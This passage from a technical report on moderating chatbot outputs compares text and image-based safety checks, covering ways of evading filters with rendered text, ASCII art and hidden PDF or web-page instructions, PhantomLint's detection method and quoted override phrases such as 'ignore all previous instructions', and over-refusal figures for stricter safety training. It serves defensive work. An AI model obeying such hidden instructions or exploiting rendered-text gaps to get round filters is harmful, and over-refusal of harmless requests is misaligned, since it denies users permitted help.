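This is good evidence that an image check can match a text check on openly harmful requests, but it covers only one image-capable guard and only user prompts. The requests were also easy, since GuardReasoner-VL caught 99 of 100 as text. Harder requests might reveal a gap between the two checks. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), a report on a related guard, GuardReasoner-VL was trained on 123,000 text, image and combined samples with worked reasoning. That may help it avoid the short, unreasoned answers that other models give to images.

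Other guards may do much worse. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 score of 0.0025 on pictures of weapons, and *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes an image-capable guard that scored 0.48 out of 100 on a set of harmful images. These sets mainly test whether a guard recognizes what a picture shows. Hateful memes are closer to rendered text because the guard must read the words as well as interpret the picture. The best F1 score on them in *SingGuard* was about 0.87.

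Qu and colleagues found that dedicated moderation classifiers caught an average of 27 per cent of undisguised hate speech shown as text in images, while general vision-language models caught 60 per cent. They did not test the same phrases as typed text, so they can't attribute all the misses to the image format. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the low score for dedicated classifiers is a reason not to assume that every image moderation tool can read text.

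### What refusals suggest

If a chatbot refuses a typed request but answers the same request in an image, its safety training may not carry over to rendered text. This is only indirect evidence of how well it judges rendered text, because a chatbot that answers a request might still have labelled it as harmful if asked.

In *Text2VLM*, Downer, Craven and colleagues (2025) moved the key words of harmful requests into an image and left numbered placeholders in the typed text. All four models they tested refused less often, even among the requests the models understood. The models also understood the prompts less well, including harmless questions. All four were older open models from the LLaVA-1.6 and VILA-1.5 families, and the researchers expected leading commercial models to understand such requests better. The models also had to piece each request together from the text and the image, which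 an image check doesn't require.

Newer models show a smaller and less consistent drop. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 472 harmful requests. The table compares refusal rates for typed requests with those for requests rendered as images, which came with a neutral typed instruction.

| Model | Typed | Rendered |
|---|---|---|
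| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 95.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% |

Refusals depended heavily on the typed question. When the same kind of image came with an unrelated harmless question, refusals ranged from 11 to 60 per cent. Those models had little reason to comment on the image. A moderator's job is to judge it, so the prompt has to include a direct question about whether the text in the image is harmful.

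These results also show that general test scores predict safety behaviour poorly. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points on arithmetic when the problems were shown as images, but only two points on refusals. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did slightly better on arithmetic from images than from text, but lost 12 points on refusals. An operator therefore can't choose a model for an image check by its score on MMLU or GSM8K.

The explanation for the arithmetic losses may still apply to some moderation decisions. Deciding whether several innocuous-looking steps add up to dangerous instructions takes more reasoning than recognising an insult, and a model that skips that reasoning could miss the connection. There seems to be no published comparison of text and image checks on long model outputs of that kind.

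### Over-flagging and the decision threshold

Adding a blank image to a request can change how readily a model refuses it. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank white picture to 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful typed requests. They tested 17 open models, some both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of 22 settings. The blank image clearly changed the refusal threshold in 17 settings, making the model stricter in ten and more lenient in seven.

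They separated two things that a single refusal rate mixes together. If *H* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The first number, *d′*, measures how well the refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The second, *c*, is the threshold, and a lower value means that the model refuses more of everything.

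With the blank image, one version of LLaVA-1.5 refused fewer harmful requests (29.3 per cent, down from 61.8) and fewer harmless ones (4.8 per cent, down from 20.9). Its *d′* was about 1.1 both times, so it had become more lenient but could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before. If a moderation model returns a score, the operator could correct such a shift by lowering the score at which the system flags an output.

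Qwen3-VL-2B moved the other way. It refused 74.1 per cent of harmless requests, up from 40.0, and 96.8 per cent of harmful ones, up from 90.1. Its *d′* fell from about 1.5 to 1.2, so part of the damage was a reduced ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which a new threshold can't restore. Over all 22 settings, *d′* showed no clear change in 11, fell in eight and rose in three.

These results cover refusals by chatbots, and GuardReasoner-VL's false positive rates barely changed between text and images. Even so, an operator should test a threshold set on typed text on both harmful and harmless rendered outputs before reusing it. MiMo-VL-7B-RL lost only 0.3 points in *VISTA-Bench*, but with a blank image the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 93.9 to 69.6 per cent.

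Guards can also flag images that contain nothing. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 guards and general models on blank images and other empty inputs, and found substantial false flagging. It found the same problem for harmless pictures paired with typed instructions that often accompany attacks, such as a request to list the steps of an activity shown in the image. The operator of an image check writes the typed prompt, and can easily avoid such wording and include blank pages among the test cases.

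Stricter training may reduce misses but cause more false alarms. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-CoT, a reasoning model that takes images. One existing method of safety training cut the success rate of attacks from 58.1 to 2.8 per cent, but it raised refusals from 30.7 to 71.7 per cent on a test set of harmless requests chosen for their alarming words or pictures. With their own method, which trains the model on its own guided answers instead of another model's, attacks succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time, but the model still refused 55.9 per cent of the harmless requests.

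## Comparing the picture with the underlying text

A text check misses words drawn in asterisks, and an image check misses white text on a white page. A service that runs both and stops an output if either flags it may catch either kind, but it also raises more false alarms, as happens when combining several models or several views of one image.

Phishing emails give some idea of how often the picture adds anything to the text. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) found that images in these emails mostly repeat what is already in the text. In a smaller group, the text left out the phishing content, so a text check could not find it, and images supplied it in roughly half of those cases.

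The operator can also compare what the two checks read. If a message contains a sentence that doesn't appear on the screen, the mismatch needs explaining even when neither check flags it as harmful, because people and chatbots rarely have a reason to write sentences that the reader can't see. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, set two conditions for a PDF whose extracted text goes to a language model. The text must contain no important claim that is missing from the visible page, as it would if it included a hidden sentence. It also must not omit a visible claim that would change the result, as it would if a word were visible only as a shape.

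Liu and Ming built 25 kinds of PDF whose extracted text differs from the visible page and sent them to seven commercial AI services. Depending on the service, between 12 and 21 of the 25 led the model to report something that the page didn't show. No model did so in 1,260 control runs without the mismatch.

### The idea's origin in web search

Search engines have long dealt with cloaking, in which a website sends a harmless page to the search engine's crawler and a different one, such as an advert for illegal goods, to people. *Cloaker Catcher* (Duan, Wang and Lee, 2017) detected cloaking by comparing the two copies. The system reduced the words, word pairs and word triples on each copy to a 64-bit signature, then counted the differing bits to estimate how much the copies differed. Pages without cloaking also change between visits, so the system first learned each site's normal variation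 from several crawls. It detected 97.1 per cent of cloaked pages with a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent.

Murray calls this work a forerunner of PhantomLint, the tool that looks for hidden instructions in documents. PhantomLint produces both versions from a single file: it extracts the text for one and renders the file as an image for the other.

### The consistency test

PhantomLint's comparison has five steps:

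1. Select a block of text from the file.
2. Find the smallest region of the page that the block occupies.
3. Render that region as an image.
4. Read the image with OCR.
5. List the words that are in the block but not in the OCR result.

The last step computes *T* \ *P*, the set of words that are in the block (*T*) but not in the picture (*P*). If this set is empty, the block passes. Otherwise, the words in it are probably hidden, and the test can detect them without identifying how they are hidden.

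The region has to be small because the same words may be visible elsewhere. Murray's paper quotes many malicious instructions in ordinary type. If the test compared whole pages, a hidden copy of one of those instructions would pass, because the OCR result would contain its words.

Text positioned off a web page produces an empty image, so OCR returns nothing and PhantomLint counts the whole block as hidden. For a PDF, it first enlarges the page area and turns on any hidden layers, because the extraction software would otherwise skip some of the text PhantomLint needs to test.

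OCR can also pick up text that a person can't see. Tesseract, for example, can read very slightly off-white text on a white background, and the test would then wrongly pass it. PhantomLint therefore blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR on them.

The tool first uses a small language model to compare the document's text with ten typical phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions" and "give a positive review". It runs the consistency test only on blocks that closely match one of these phrases, and it reports only words that are both suspicious and hidden.

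### PhantomLint's results

Murray made 26 test documents (16 PDFs and 10 web pages) that hid an instruction in nine ways, including matching colours, tiny type, covering objects and a deceptive font. PhantomLint found the hidden text in all of them. It also found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them, including 65 CVs and 42 preprints. It did not flag six documents whose instructions were visible.

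The perfect score on real documents is limited evidence of PhantomLint's accuracy, because Murray found most of the documents by searching Google for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", and several of those phrases are nearly the same as the ones PhantomLint looks for. A hidden instruction in unusual words would have been harder for Murray to find and for the tool to select. Even for documents like these, zero misses in 113 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.6 per cent.

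To measure false alarms, Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. It flagged three, all wrongly, for a false positive rate of 0.092 per cent. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.27 per cent. In two of the papers, OCR had failed on letters outside the English alphabet, next to wording that resembled an instruction. The third had a long block of deliberately very small type that OCR couldn't read well.

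Testing only suspicious blocks keeps the error rate low because two things must go wrong in the same place, as they did in all three errors. If OCR misreads one word in a thousand, a paper of 10,000 words would produce about ten false differences, and a tool that tested everything would flag nearly every paper. A single suspicious block of 100 words has about a 10 per cent chance of containing a misreading, and the misread word must also fall within the suspicious phrase. Most papers have no suspicious block at all. Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *PDF Mirage*, had already rejected OCR of whole papers, which contain 50,000 to 75,000 characters, because it was slow and produced many false positives.

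The drawback is that the tool never examines hidden text that its selection step misses. In output moderation, the service's own text check could make this selection, with its threshold set low enough to flag anything doubtful.

PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper. Murray attributes the lower average mentioned earlier, 44 seconds for the 119 real documents, to their length, since many are CVs of one or two pages. But CVs are much shorter than conference papers, and the average is only about a third lower, so part of the time is probably spent on steps that don't depend on length, such as loading the language model, which a permanently running service would do only once.

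### Words that only the picture contains

PhantomLint looks for words that are in the file but missing from the picture, because it is meant to catch hidden instructions, which reach the model but not the person. Moderating outputs also requires the reverse comparison, *P* \ *T*, because a harmful word may appear on the screen without being in the string.

Take a harmless message in three parts:

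| Part of the message | Words in the string | Words in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary sentence | water the fern on Monday | water the fern on Monday |
| White type on a white page | feed the cat | none |
| Large letters in asterisks | none | HI |

Over the whole message, *T* is {water, the, fern, on, Monday, feed, cat} and *P* is {water, the, fern, on, Monday, HI}. The two comparisons give

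*T* \ *P* = {feed, cat}

*P* \ *T* = {HI}

The first list should also include the hidden "the", but it doesn't because the same word is visible in the ordinary sentence. Testing the white sentence in its own region gives all three words.

The second list depends on which program reads the image. Tesseract would return the asterisks but not the word HI, so *P* \ *T* would be empty and the message would seem consistent. A vision-language model might read HI, but it might also guess at words that aren't on the screen, and each such guess would add a false entry to the list.

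The reverse comparison therefore needs its own selection step, which has to start from the picture because there is no text block to start from. The system reads the rendered image, runs its moderation model on the text it finds, and locates any flagged words. It then looks up the characters in the string that correspond to each word's location. For HI it would find only asterisks and spaces, which supports the conclusion that the word exists only as a shape. There seems to be no published test of this procedure on model outputs.

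The nearest evidence comes from email. Betts, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Content Concealment in Email*, rendered spam in a browser, read the screenshots with OCR and compared the words with those in the source. They measured the difference with the Jaccard distance:

1 − |*T* ∩ *P*| / |*T* ∪ *P*|

The distance between the two versions is the share of their different words that appear in only one version. The message above has eight different words, five of which are in both versions, so its distance is 1 − 5/8, or 0.375. In a sample of 984 emails, the mean distance was 0.22 for the 370 with concealed content and 0.07 for the rest.

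Emails with nothing to hide also differed from their pictures, so a low threshold would cause false alarms, while a high one would miss small changes. In 186 of the emails, the sender had broken up words with invisible characters, so that a filter found fragments where the recipient saw a normal word. This alters only a few words in a long message but affects both lists, because the fragments are only in the string and the intact word is only in the picture. A moderator should keep the two lists separate, since a single distance doesn't show which version contains the extra words. Betts, Spero and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Malicious Email Content Concealment with Text Similarity Metrics*, compared several text similarity measures on a few thousand emails and found important differences in how well they worked.

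Comparing sets of words ignores their order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, as do the correct reading of a table and one in which a program has read across the columns by mistake. Liu and Ming write that no check based on differences can detect a reordered string, but this is true only of checks that ignore order. Comparing pairs of neighbouring words, as Duan and colleagues did, distinguishes the two sentences about the dog because they have no pair in common. However, OCR errors add more noise to this comparison, since one misread word usually affects two pairs.

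### What to do with each result

When one check flags an output and the other passes it, the string and the picture may contain different words, or the checks may have judged the same words differently. The second explanation is fairly likely, because some models change their answers a lot when text becomes an image. The consistency test helps to tell the two apart.

| Text check | Image check | Next step | Decision |
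|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | None | Block the output |
| Passes | Flags | Look for the flagged words in the string | If they are absent, block the output, or ask a person if the reader is unsure. If they are present in the same order, follow the text check. |
| Flags | Passes | Run the consistency test on the flagged block | If the block is hidden, remove it. If it is visible, follow the text check. |
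| Passes | Passes | Compare the words if the format can hide text | Deliver the output, but review large unexplained differences |

For visible prose, it makes sense to follow the text check because models can usually judge text more easily than images. The exception is when the layout changes how the words combine, which is why the second row covers order. Removing hidden text, as in the third row, protects other programs that may later read the output, even though the user would never have seen that text.

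Many mismatches in the last row are harmless, so a check should tolerate some of them. Wermelinger (2025), in *Invisible Ink*, notes that invisible content is widespread in PDFs. Scanned documents often have a layer of OCR text behind the image so that people can search them, and accessibility features store alternative wording for screen readers. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) collected 225 natural mismatches between page structure and screen on live websites, with causes such as accessibility labels that differ from the visible text and clocks or tickers that changed before the screenshot. The reverse list also includes harmless mismatches, such as the numbers of an ordered list, which a browser draws although the HTML doesn't contain them.

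Cloaking researchers set their thresholds by measuring this ordinary variation. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) studies sites that serve different content to AI agents. In part of its data, it used a threshold of 8 tokens of excess text for static pages and 16 for changeable ones, and the researchers fetched every flagged page again days later. A finished chatbot answer normally stays the same while the service checks it, so an operator can probably use a stricter threshold. The check would still have to exempt accessibility labels and similar HTML features.

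### Inspecting the file without OCR

A program can often find hidden text without reading a picture, because the file records the colour, size and position of its text. Wermelinger rates such a checker as fast and light on resources, and rendering with OCR as very slow and very resource-intensive. For web pages, *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) reads each element's final style from the browser and looks for transparent or tiny text. Checking the file replaces only the forward comparison, because it finds nothing wrong with an ASCII-art word, whose characters are all visible.

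File checkers can also miss text whose visibility depends on other objects. Betts and colleagues give the example of red text placed over a separate red element. The text's own style looks normal, and the text disappears only when the browser draws both. Wermelinger describes an intermediate method that renders the page and removes any content that doesn't affect the picture. This method doesn't use OCR, so misread words can't cause false alarms, but it may keep illegible text that changes a few pixels.

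Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested file inspection in *CrackedPDFs*. They generated one-page documents such as memos, invoices and course handouts, and made versions with an instruction that a parser could extract but a person couldn't see. They also made matched harmless versions from the same originals, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising altered files. The collection has 29,322 PDFs from 4,983 originals, and 9,774 of the PDFs contain a hidden instruction.

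Their main detector combines features of the file, such as counts of white, tiny or off-page text, with the extracted words. On 2,919 test documents, it caught 971 of 973 hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, for an F1 score of 0.960. It classified 95.9 per cent of files correctly on a balanced set of the 973 injected files and their 973 harmless counterparts. Nearly all the false alarms must therefore have been among these counterparts, about 8 per cent of which were flagged, and almost none among the untouched originals. The detector still gave every injected file a higher score than its counterpart, so the errors came from using one threshold for all documents.

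Neither the extracted text nor the file's structure was enough alone. PromptGuard, a classifier given only the extracted text, caught 25 per cent of the instructions. Two models that used only the file's structure had F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.65, and flagging every document would have scored 0.50. Another text-only model scored perfectly, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian found that it relied on markers and stock phrases left by their generator. They removed such markers before training the main detector.

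The results apply to synthetic documents and known hiding methods. The detector's performance sometimes fell sharply on a family of attacks left out of its training. For instructions spelled out as acrostics, it ranked the injected file above its counterpart only 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

Liu and Ming tried a simpler scanner, with fixed rules for each of their 25 mismatches, on published files. It flagged hidden text in 0.48 per cent of 5,000 PDFs from the web and 0.11 per cent of 4,722 academic papers. But it also reported font problems in 6.81 per cent of the papers, mostly because common typesetting software leaves out information that text extraction needs. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these reports and found them all harmless. The scanner took under 0.3 seconds per paper, while rendering and OCR took more than 20, so they recommend using it to choose which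 files need the slower comparison, and not to block files by itself.

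## Cost, delay and when to run the check

Checking an image with a small model costs a fraction of a cent, and the model's answer often costs more than the image input. Delay and false alarms are better reasons than price to check only some outputs.

### The price of one check

The operator pays to render the image on its own machines, which uses no tokens. Providers of vision-language models charge by the token for the image input, the model's answer, and any second pass, such as one for another scale or a transcript.

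The code block from the earlier example, with 80 columns and 25 lines, makes an image of 800 by 500 pixels. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, counts one visual token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels and rounds partial patches up:

⌈800 / 28⌉ × ⌈500 / 28⌉ = 29 × 18 = 522 tokens

OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and, for GPT-6 Astra, multiplies the count by 1.2:

25 × 16 × 1.2 = 480 tokens

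A full block has 2,000 characters. English prose averages roughly four characters per token, so the block would take about 500 tokens as text, nearly the same as the image. Anthropic warns that its newer tokenizer may use up to 35 per cent more tokens for the same text, which could bring the total to 675. Short replies are cheaper as text because the provider also charges for blank pixels. A 200-character reply takes about 50 text tokens, but rendered as three lines of the same width, it fills an image of 800 by 60 pixels, which takes 87 visual tokens under Anthropic's rule.

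The number of text tokens in ASCII art varies more. If the tokenizer turned every run of asterisks or spaces into one token, the HI from the first section would take 27 tokens, including line breaks. A full block with 20 such runs per line would take about 525. A drawing whose symbols keep changing could take close to one token per character, or 2,000. The image always takes 522 tokens, because the count depends on its size and not on what it shows.

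The table gives the cost of a million checks of the 800 by 500 image at Anthropic's and OpenAI's list prices in late 2026. It assumes 100 tokens of instructions per check and compares a one-word verdict (5 tokens) with an explained verdict (300 tokens).

| Model | Image and instructions | One-word verdict adds | Explained verdict adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $62 | $2.50 | $150 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2,488 | $100 | $6,000 |
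| GPT-6 Astra | $5,800 | $250 | $15,000 |

Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on all three models, so on the Claude models an answer of about 105 tokens costs as much as the image. Transcribing a full block of prose takes about 500 output tokens, which cost nearly five times as much as the image. A second view at one-fifth scale costs almost nothing, because 160 by 100 pixels comes to 24 tokens under either company's rule. Anthropic warns that Claude may make mistakes on images under 200 pixels, so an operator should test views this small before relying on them.

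Size limits can also override the scale the operator chose. Anthropic's newer models shrink any image whose longer side exceeds 2,576 pixels. An output with 20-pixel lines passes that limit after 128 lines. Developers can choose to receive an error instead, which is safer for moderation. OpenAI's "low" detail setting fits the image within 512 by 512 pixels, so it would shrink the example to 64 per cent of its width and height.

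### Longer answers from reasoning models

A model may also write a longer answer when its input is an image. Ge (2026), in *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, gave five vision-language models the same documents as text and as images. The four general-purpose models wrote 1.5 to 3.5 times as many tokens in response to the images as to the text. Answers were longer even without compression. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash received images that took up about as many tokens as the text, its answers were still 1.55 to 2.26 times as long.

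Sun and colleagues found the opposite, that models gave much shorter answers to questions in images. Ge suggests the difference may depend on whether a model reasons explicitly before it answers. A model without a reasoning phase may answer too soon when reading is hard, while a reasoning model uses more tokens. The two studies also used different models, tasks and rendering settings, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

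Unreadable text does not seem to cause the extra reasoning. When Ge had Kimi-K3 transcribe the images and answer from its own transcripts, its reasoning was as short as with the original text, and its accuracy recovered. But transcribing a whole article took about 12,300 output tokens, more than the shorter reasoning saved.

A few very long answers account for much of the expense. For three of the models, the longest 10 per cent of answers to image questions used 51 to 61 per cent of the output tokens. On one task, about a quarter of Kimi-K3's answers hit the 16,000-token limit before reaching a conclusion. A moderation service therefore needs a cap on reasoning and a rule for handling checks that reach the cap. Asking for at most 300 tokens of thinking cut costs considerably, but the models still reasoned 1.6 to 2 times as long about images as about text under the same limit.

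Ge tested question answering and summarisation, which may need more reasoning than a yes-or-no moderation question. An operator should still measure answer length on rendered outputs, because a price estimate based on text checks could be far too low.

### When a picture takes fewer tokens than its text

The example could use fewer than 522 tokens, because smaller type fits more words into each patch. Several research groups use this to shorten long documents, a technique called optical compression. *VTCBench* (2025), a test of the technique, defines the compression ratio as the number of text tokens divided by the number of visual tokens. The code block filled with prose has a ratio of about 1. At half the width and height, it would take 135 visual tokens on Claude, for a ratio of about 3.7.

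*DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) measured how accurately a model could turn such images back into text. The test used 100 English pages and two image sizes, 100 and 64 visual tokens. The table shows the compression ratio and the precision of the recovered text for three groups of pages.

| Text tokens on the page | 100 visual tokens | 64 visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 6.7×, 98.5% | 10.5×, 96.5% |
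| 900–1,000 | 9.7×, 96.8% | 15.1×, 85.9% |
| 1,200–1,300 | 12.6×, 87.1% | 19.7×, 59.1% |

The longest group has only four pages, but precision falls steadily across the full set of results. Wei and colleagues suggest that the loss at high compression could be useful as a form of forgetting, with a chatbot keeping recent messages sharp and letting old ones blur. That may suit a chatbot's memory, but a moderator has to read the whole output.

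Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Glyph*, trained a model to answer questions from compressed pages instead of transcribing them. With average compression of about 3.3 times, it scored 50.6 per cent on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, while the text model Qwen3-8B scored 47.5. On Ruler, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts in long inputs, the result depended on resolution:

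| Dots per inch | Average compression | Ruler score |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 4.0× | 72.2% |
| 96 | 2.2× | 91.2% |
| 120 | 1.2× | 94.7% |

Similar-sized text models scored 86 to 89 per cent, so modest compression can work well with a model trained for it. But comparing different models hides some of the loss. *How to Utilize Complementary Vision-Text Information for 2D Structure Understanding* (2026) largely reproduced Glyph's results, then found that supplying the same content as text gave better results on most benchmarks. In Ge's tests on long articles, Glyph's accuracy fell from 79.3 per cent with text to 68.1 per cent with images.

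General-purpose models tolerate less compression. Qwen3.8-27B lost 4.4 points in Ge's tests at a ratio of 1.36 and 11.8 points at 2.41. It also reasoned longer, so the images cost more than the text at both ratios when output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek saved about 10 to 15 per cent on the same articles but lost two to three points of accuracy. Those articles averaged 5,900 text tokens. Most chat replies are far shorter, so there is much less input to save on.

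### Why moderation can't accept the loss

A few misread words hardly matter in a summary of a novel, but they can reverse a moderation decision. If 97 per cent precision means that three words in every hundred are wrong, scattered at random, the probability of reading a ten-word sentence correctly is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 per cent. At 60 per cent precision, it would be under 1 per cent. Many errors would leave the meaning clear, but a missing "not" or a changed quantity could alter it.

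Errors are also more common in unusual text. Cheng and colleagues left one Ruler task out of their results because vision-language models so often misorder or misread its long random identifiers. *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?* (2026) found that images of code preserved broad context well but lost fine-grained symbols. Chemical names, web addresses and disguised insults are similarly unusual. Someone trying to evade a filter can choose such strings, so an average error rate on ordinary pages understates the risk.

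DeepSeek-OCR often guesses when letters are unclear (see the section on OCR). Liang and colleagues replaced key words with absurd ones that kept the text looking like English. Precision fell by 11.2 percentage points when pages were compressed to 64 visual tokens, but by only 0.6 points with 256. The more an operator compresses a page, the more the transcript reflects what a sentence would normally contain, so heavy compression makes the transcript a poor basis for judging abnormal text.

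A model that recognises every character in an image may still answer questions less accurately than it would from text. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, gave models images of only the passages needed to answer a question. With characters 15 pixels tall, Qwen3-VL-8B could transcribe the answer for 84 per cent of the questions. It answered 66.4 per cent of those correctly from its own transcript, but 55.7 per cent from the image. Answers from images matched those from transcripts only at 24 pixels, which took 2.6 times as many visual tokens and so removed much of the saving.

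Transcribing first helped with words, but it lowered accuracy by 8.3 points when the evidence was purely pictorial, which is closer to ASCII art. So it makes sense to use the text check for ordinary prose and add tiny images only as an extra view for finding large letters.

If the only aim is to save tokens, rendering text as an image may not be the best method. *Context Cascade Compression* (2025) compresses text into learned vectors without drawing it, and recovered 98.4 per cent of the text at nearly 20 times compression. Such a system would not help an image check, because it doesn't represent how the output looks.

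### How long a check takes

Ge's measurements give a rough idea of the delay. Laying out a document's text took 11 to 12 milliseconds, and the server then drew the pages on its graphics processors. With that set-up, DeepSeek took an average of 0.46 seconds to produce its first token for images and 0.45 seconds for text. When a separate program sent the pages as PNG files instead, the average for images rose to 1.22 seconds. Most of the extra time went on moving and preparing the pixels, not on running the vision encoder.

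These averages include documents of up to 128,000 tokens. For documents of 8,000 tokens, the first token came after 0.23 seconds for images and 0.18 seconds for text. DeepSeek then took 6.8 milliseconds per token, so a five-token verdict would arrive in under 0.3 seconds and a 300-token explanation in about 2.3 seconds. Kimi-K3 took about 25 milliseconds per token, so the same explanation would take more than seven seconds, not counting the wait for the first token. Both models ran on large GPU servers with one request at a time, and a busy commercial service could be slower.

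The complete answers in Ge's tests took much longer because the models reasoned. DeepSeek averaged 8.1 seconds with images and 3.6 with text, and Kimi-K3 averaged 31.4 and 14.5. Few chat services could delay an answer by half a minute. A short verdict without reasoning is fast enough for live use, but reasoning may improve the model's judgment.

A small OCR model needs little processor time per page. Wei and colleagues report processing more than 200,000 pages a day on one A100 graphics processor, or about 0.43 seconds per page. This figure is for bulk processing, so a single page could take longer from start to finish. There seem to be no published timings for a headless browser rendering chat-length outputs, and PhantomLint's timings are for whole documents.

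### Choosing which outputs to check

Routing keeps these delays away from most users. A short program scans each finished block for signs that its rendered appearance might differ from its text, and sends only the blocks it flags to the renderer. The scan counts characters, which takes far less time than a model call, so it can run on every output.

| Signal in the string | What it may indicate | Harmless outputs with the same signal |
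|---|---|---|
| One symbol repeated many times | Large letters with a single fill character | Divider lines, progress bars |
| Long runs of spaces inside lines | Gaps between strokes or columns | Aligned code comments, terminal output |
| Characters aligned over several lines | Stems of large letters, vertical words | Tables, directory trees |
| HTML or SVG | Hidden, moved or drawn text | Web pages, charts |
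| Invisible characters or direction controls | Encoding tricks | Some emoji, Arabic and Hebrew text |

The HI drawing would trigger the first three. It has no letters or digits, asterisks make up 45 per cent of its characters, and its first column has five consecutive asterisks. If a language model already runs the text check, it could also label anything that looks like ASCII art, as another signal.

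Both the program and the model can miss large letters filled with ordinary prose, because the characters look normal. The layout may still reveal them, since ordinary prose doesn't break off mid-sentence, leave a six-space gap and resume at the same column on the next line. A service could also send every multi-line code block to the image check, which would catch more of these drawings but delay a lot of ordinary code.

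Routing by format is easier than predicting how a model will behave. Ge tried to predict which questions would make Kimi-K3 reason at length, and the scores of eight ready-made routers correlated with the actual length at 0.25 at most. A router trained for the purpose learned to recognise types of task but performed close to chance within each type. The router for an image check mostly has to recognise the type of output, since the reader makes the harder judgment afterwards.

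The router should use a loose threshold for sending outputs to the image check. Checking a harmless output costs a fraction of a cent and adds some delay, while a harmful drawing that the router misses never gets that check.

### Flagging all ASCII art

A simpler policy is to block everything the router selects, without rendering it. This needs no reader and also blocks unreadable fills, provided the router recognises them. But it also blocks directory trees, box-and-arrow diagrams, aligned tables, chessboards and the banners that many command-line programs print. Programmers would notice quickly, because these layouts are often the clearest way to answer their questions.

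Suppose the router selects 20,000 of a million outputs, and 95 of those selected are harmful. Blocking all 20,000 would also block 19,905 harmless outputs, or about 210 for every harmful one. A milder option would be to ask the model to rewrite each selected answer without character drawings, which would preserve most explanations but still ruin diagrams and some code.

The policy could suit a service that rarely needs layout, such as an airline's customer-service bot. For a coding assistant, the image check is worth running because it can let most harmless drawings through.

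### Rare harm and false alarms

Harmful drawings are probably rare, though there seem to be no published figures for how often they appear in model outputs. When harm is rare, even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. If *N* outputs include *H* harmful ones, and the check has detection rate *D* and false positive rate *F*, then

true alarms = *D* × *H*

false alarms = *F* × (*N* − *H*)

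Suppose 100 of a million outputs are harmful, and the check has a detection rate of 60 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Checking everything gives 60 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so 5.7 per cent of alarms are correct. If the router first selects the 20,000 outputs above, the check gives 57 true alarms and about 20 false ones, so 74 per cent of alarms are correct.

That second result assumes that the false positive rate stays at 0.1 per cent, which is unlikely. The 0.1 per cent figure is an average that includes 980,000 mostly easy outputs. The router selects outputs that resemble harmful drawings, which are the ones a vision-language model is most likely to misread. A dense table or diagram, for example, is more likely than a plain paragraph to make the model detect a hidden word where there is none.

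In the worst case consistent with that average, all 1,000 false alarms come from the routed outputs. The routed outputs then have a false positive rate of about 5 per cent, and routing removes none of the false alarms. The table includes an intermediate case.

| | Check everything | Route, 0.1% | Route, 1% | Route, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs checked | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
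| True alarms | 60 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 20 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 5.7% | 74% | 22% | 5.4% |

The higher false positive rates are realistic. Qu and colleagues' trained detector wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of harmless pictures that resembled the harmful ones, and Chen and Soydaner's flagged about 9 per cent. An operator therefore has to measure the false positive rate on routed outputs that include plenty of real tables, code and diagrams.

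If a person reviews each alarm for two minutes, checking everything takes about 35 hours of review per million outputs. Routing cuts this to two and a half hours at the 0.1 per cent rate and about eight and a half at 1 per cent. With the cheapest model in the price table, the reviewer's time would cost far more than the tokens.

Routing also makes a better reader affordable. Explained verdicts from Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $170 for the 20,000 routed outputs, compared with about $8,500 for the full million. If the better reader raised detection from 60 to 80 per cent, the service would catch 76 harmful outputs instead of 57. With the original reader, even a perfect router would raise the total only to 60.

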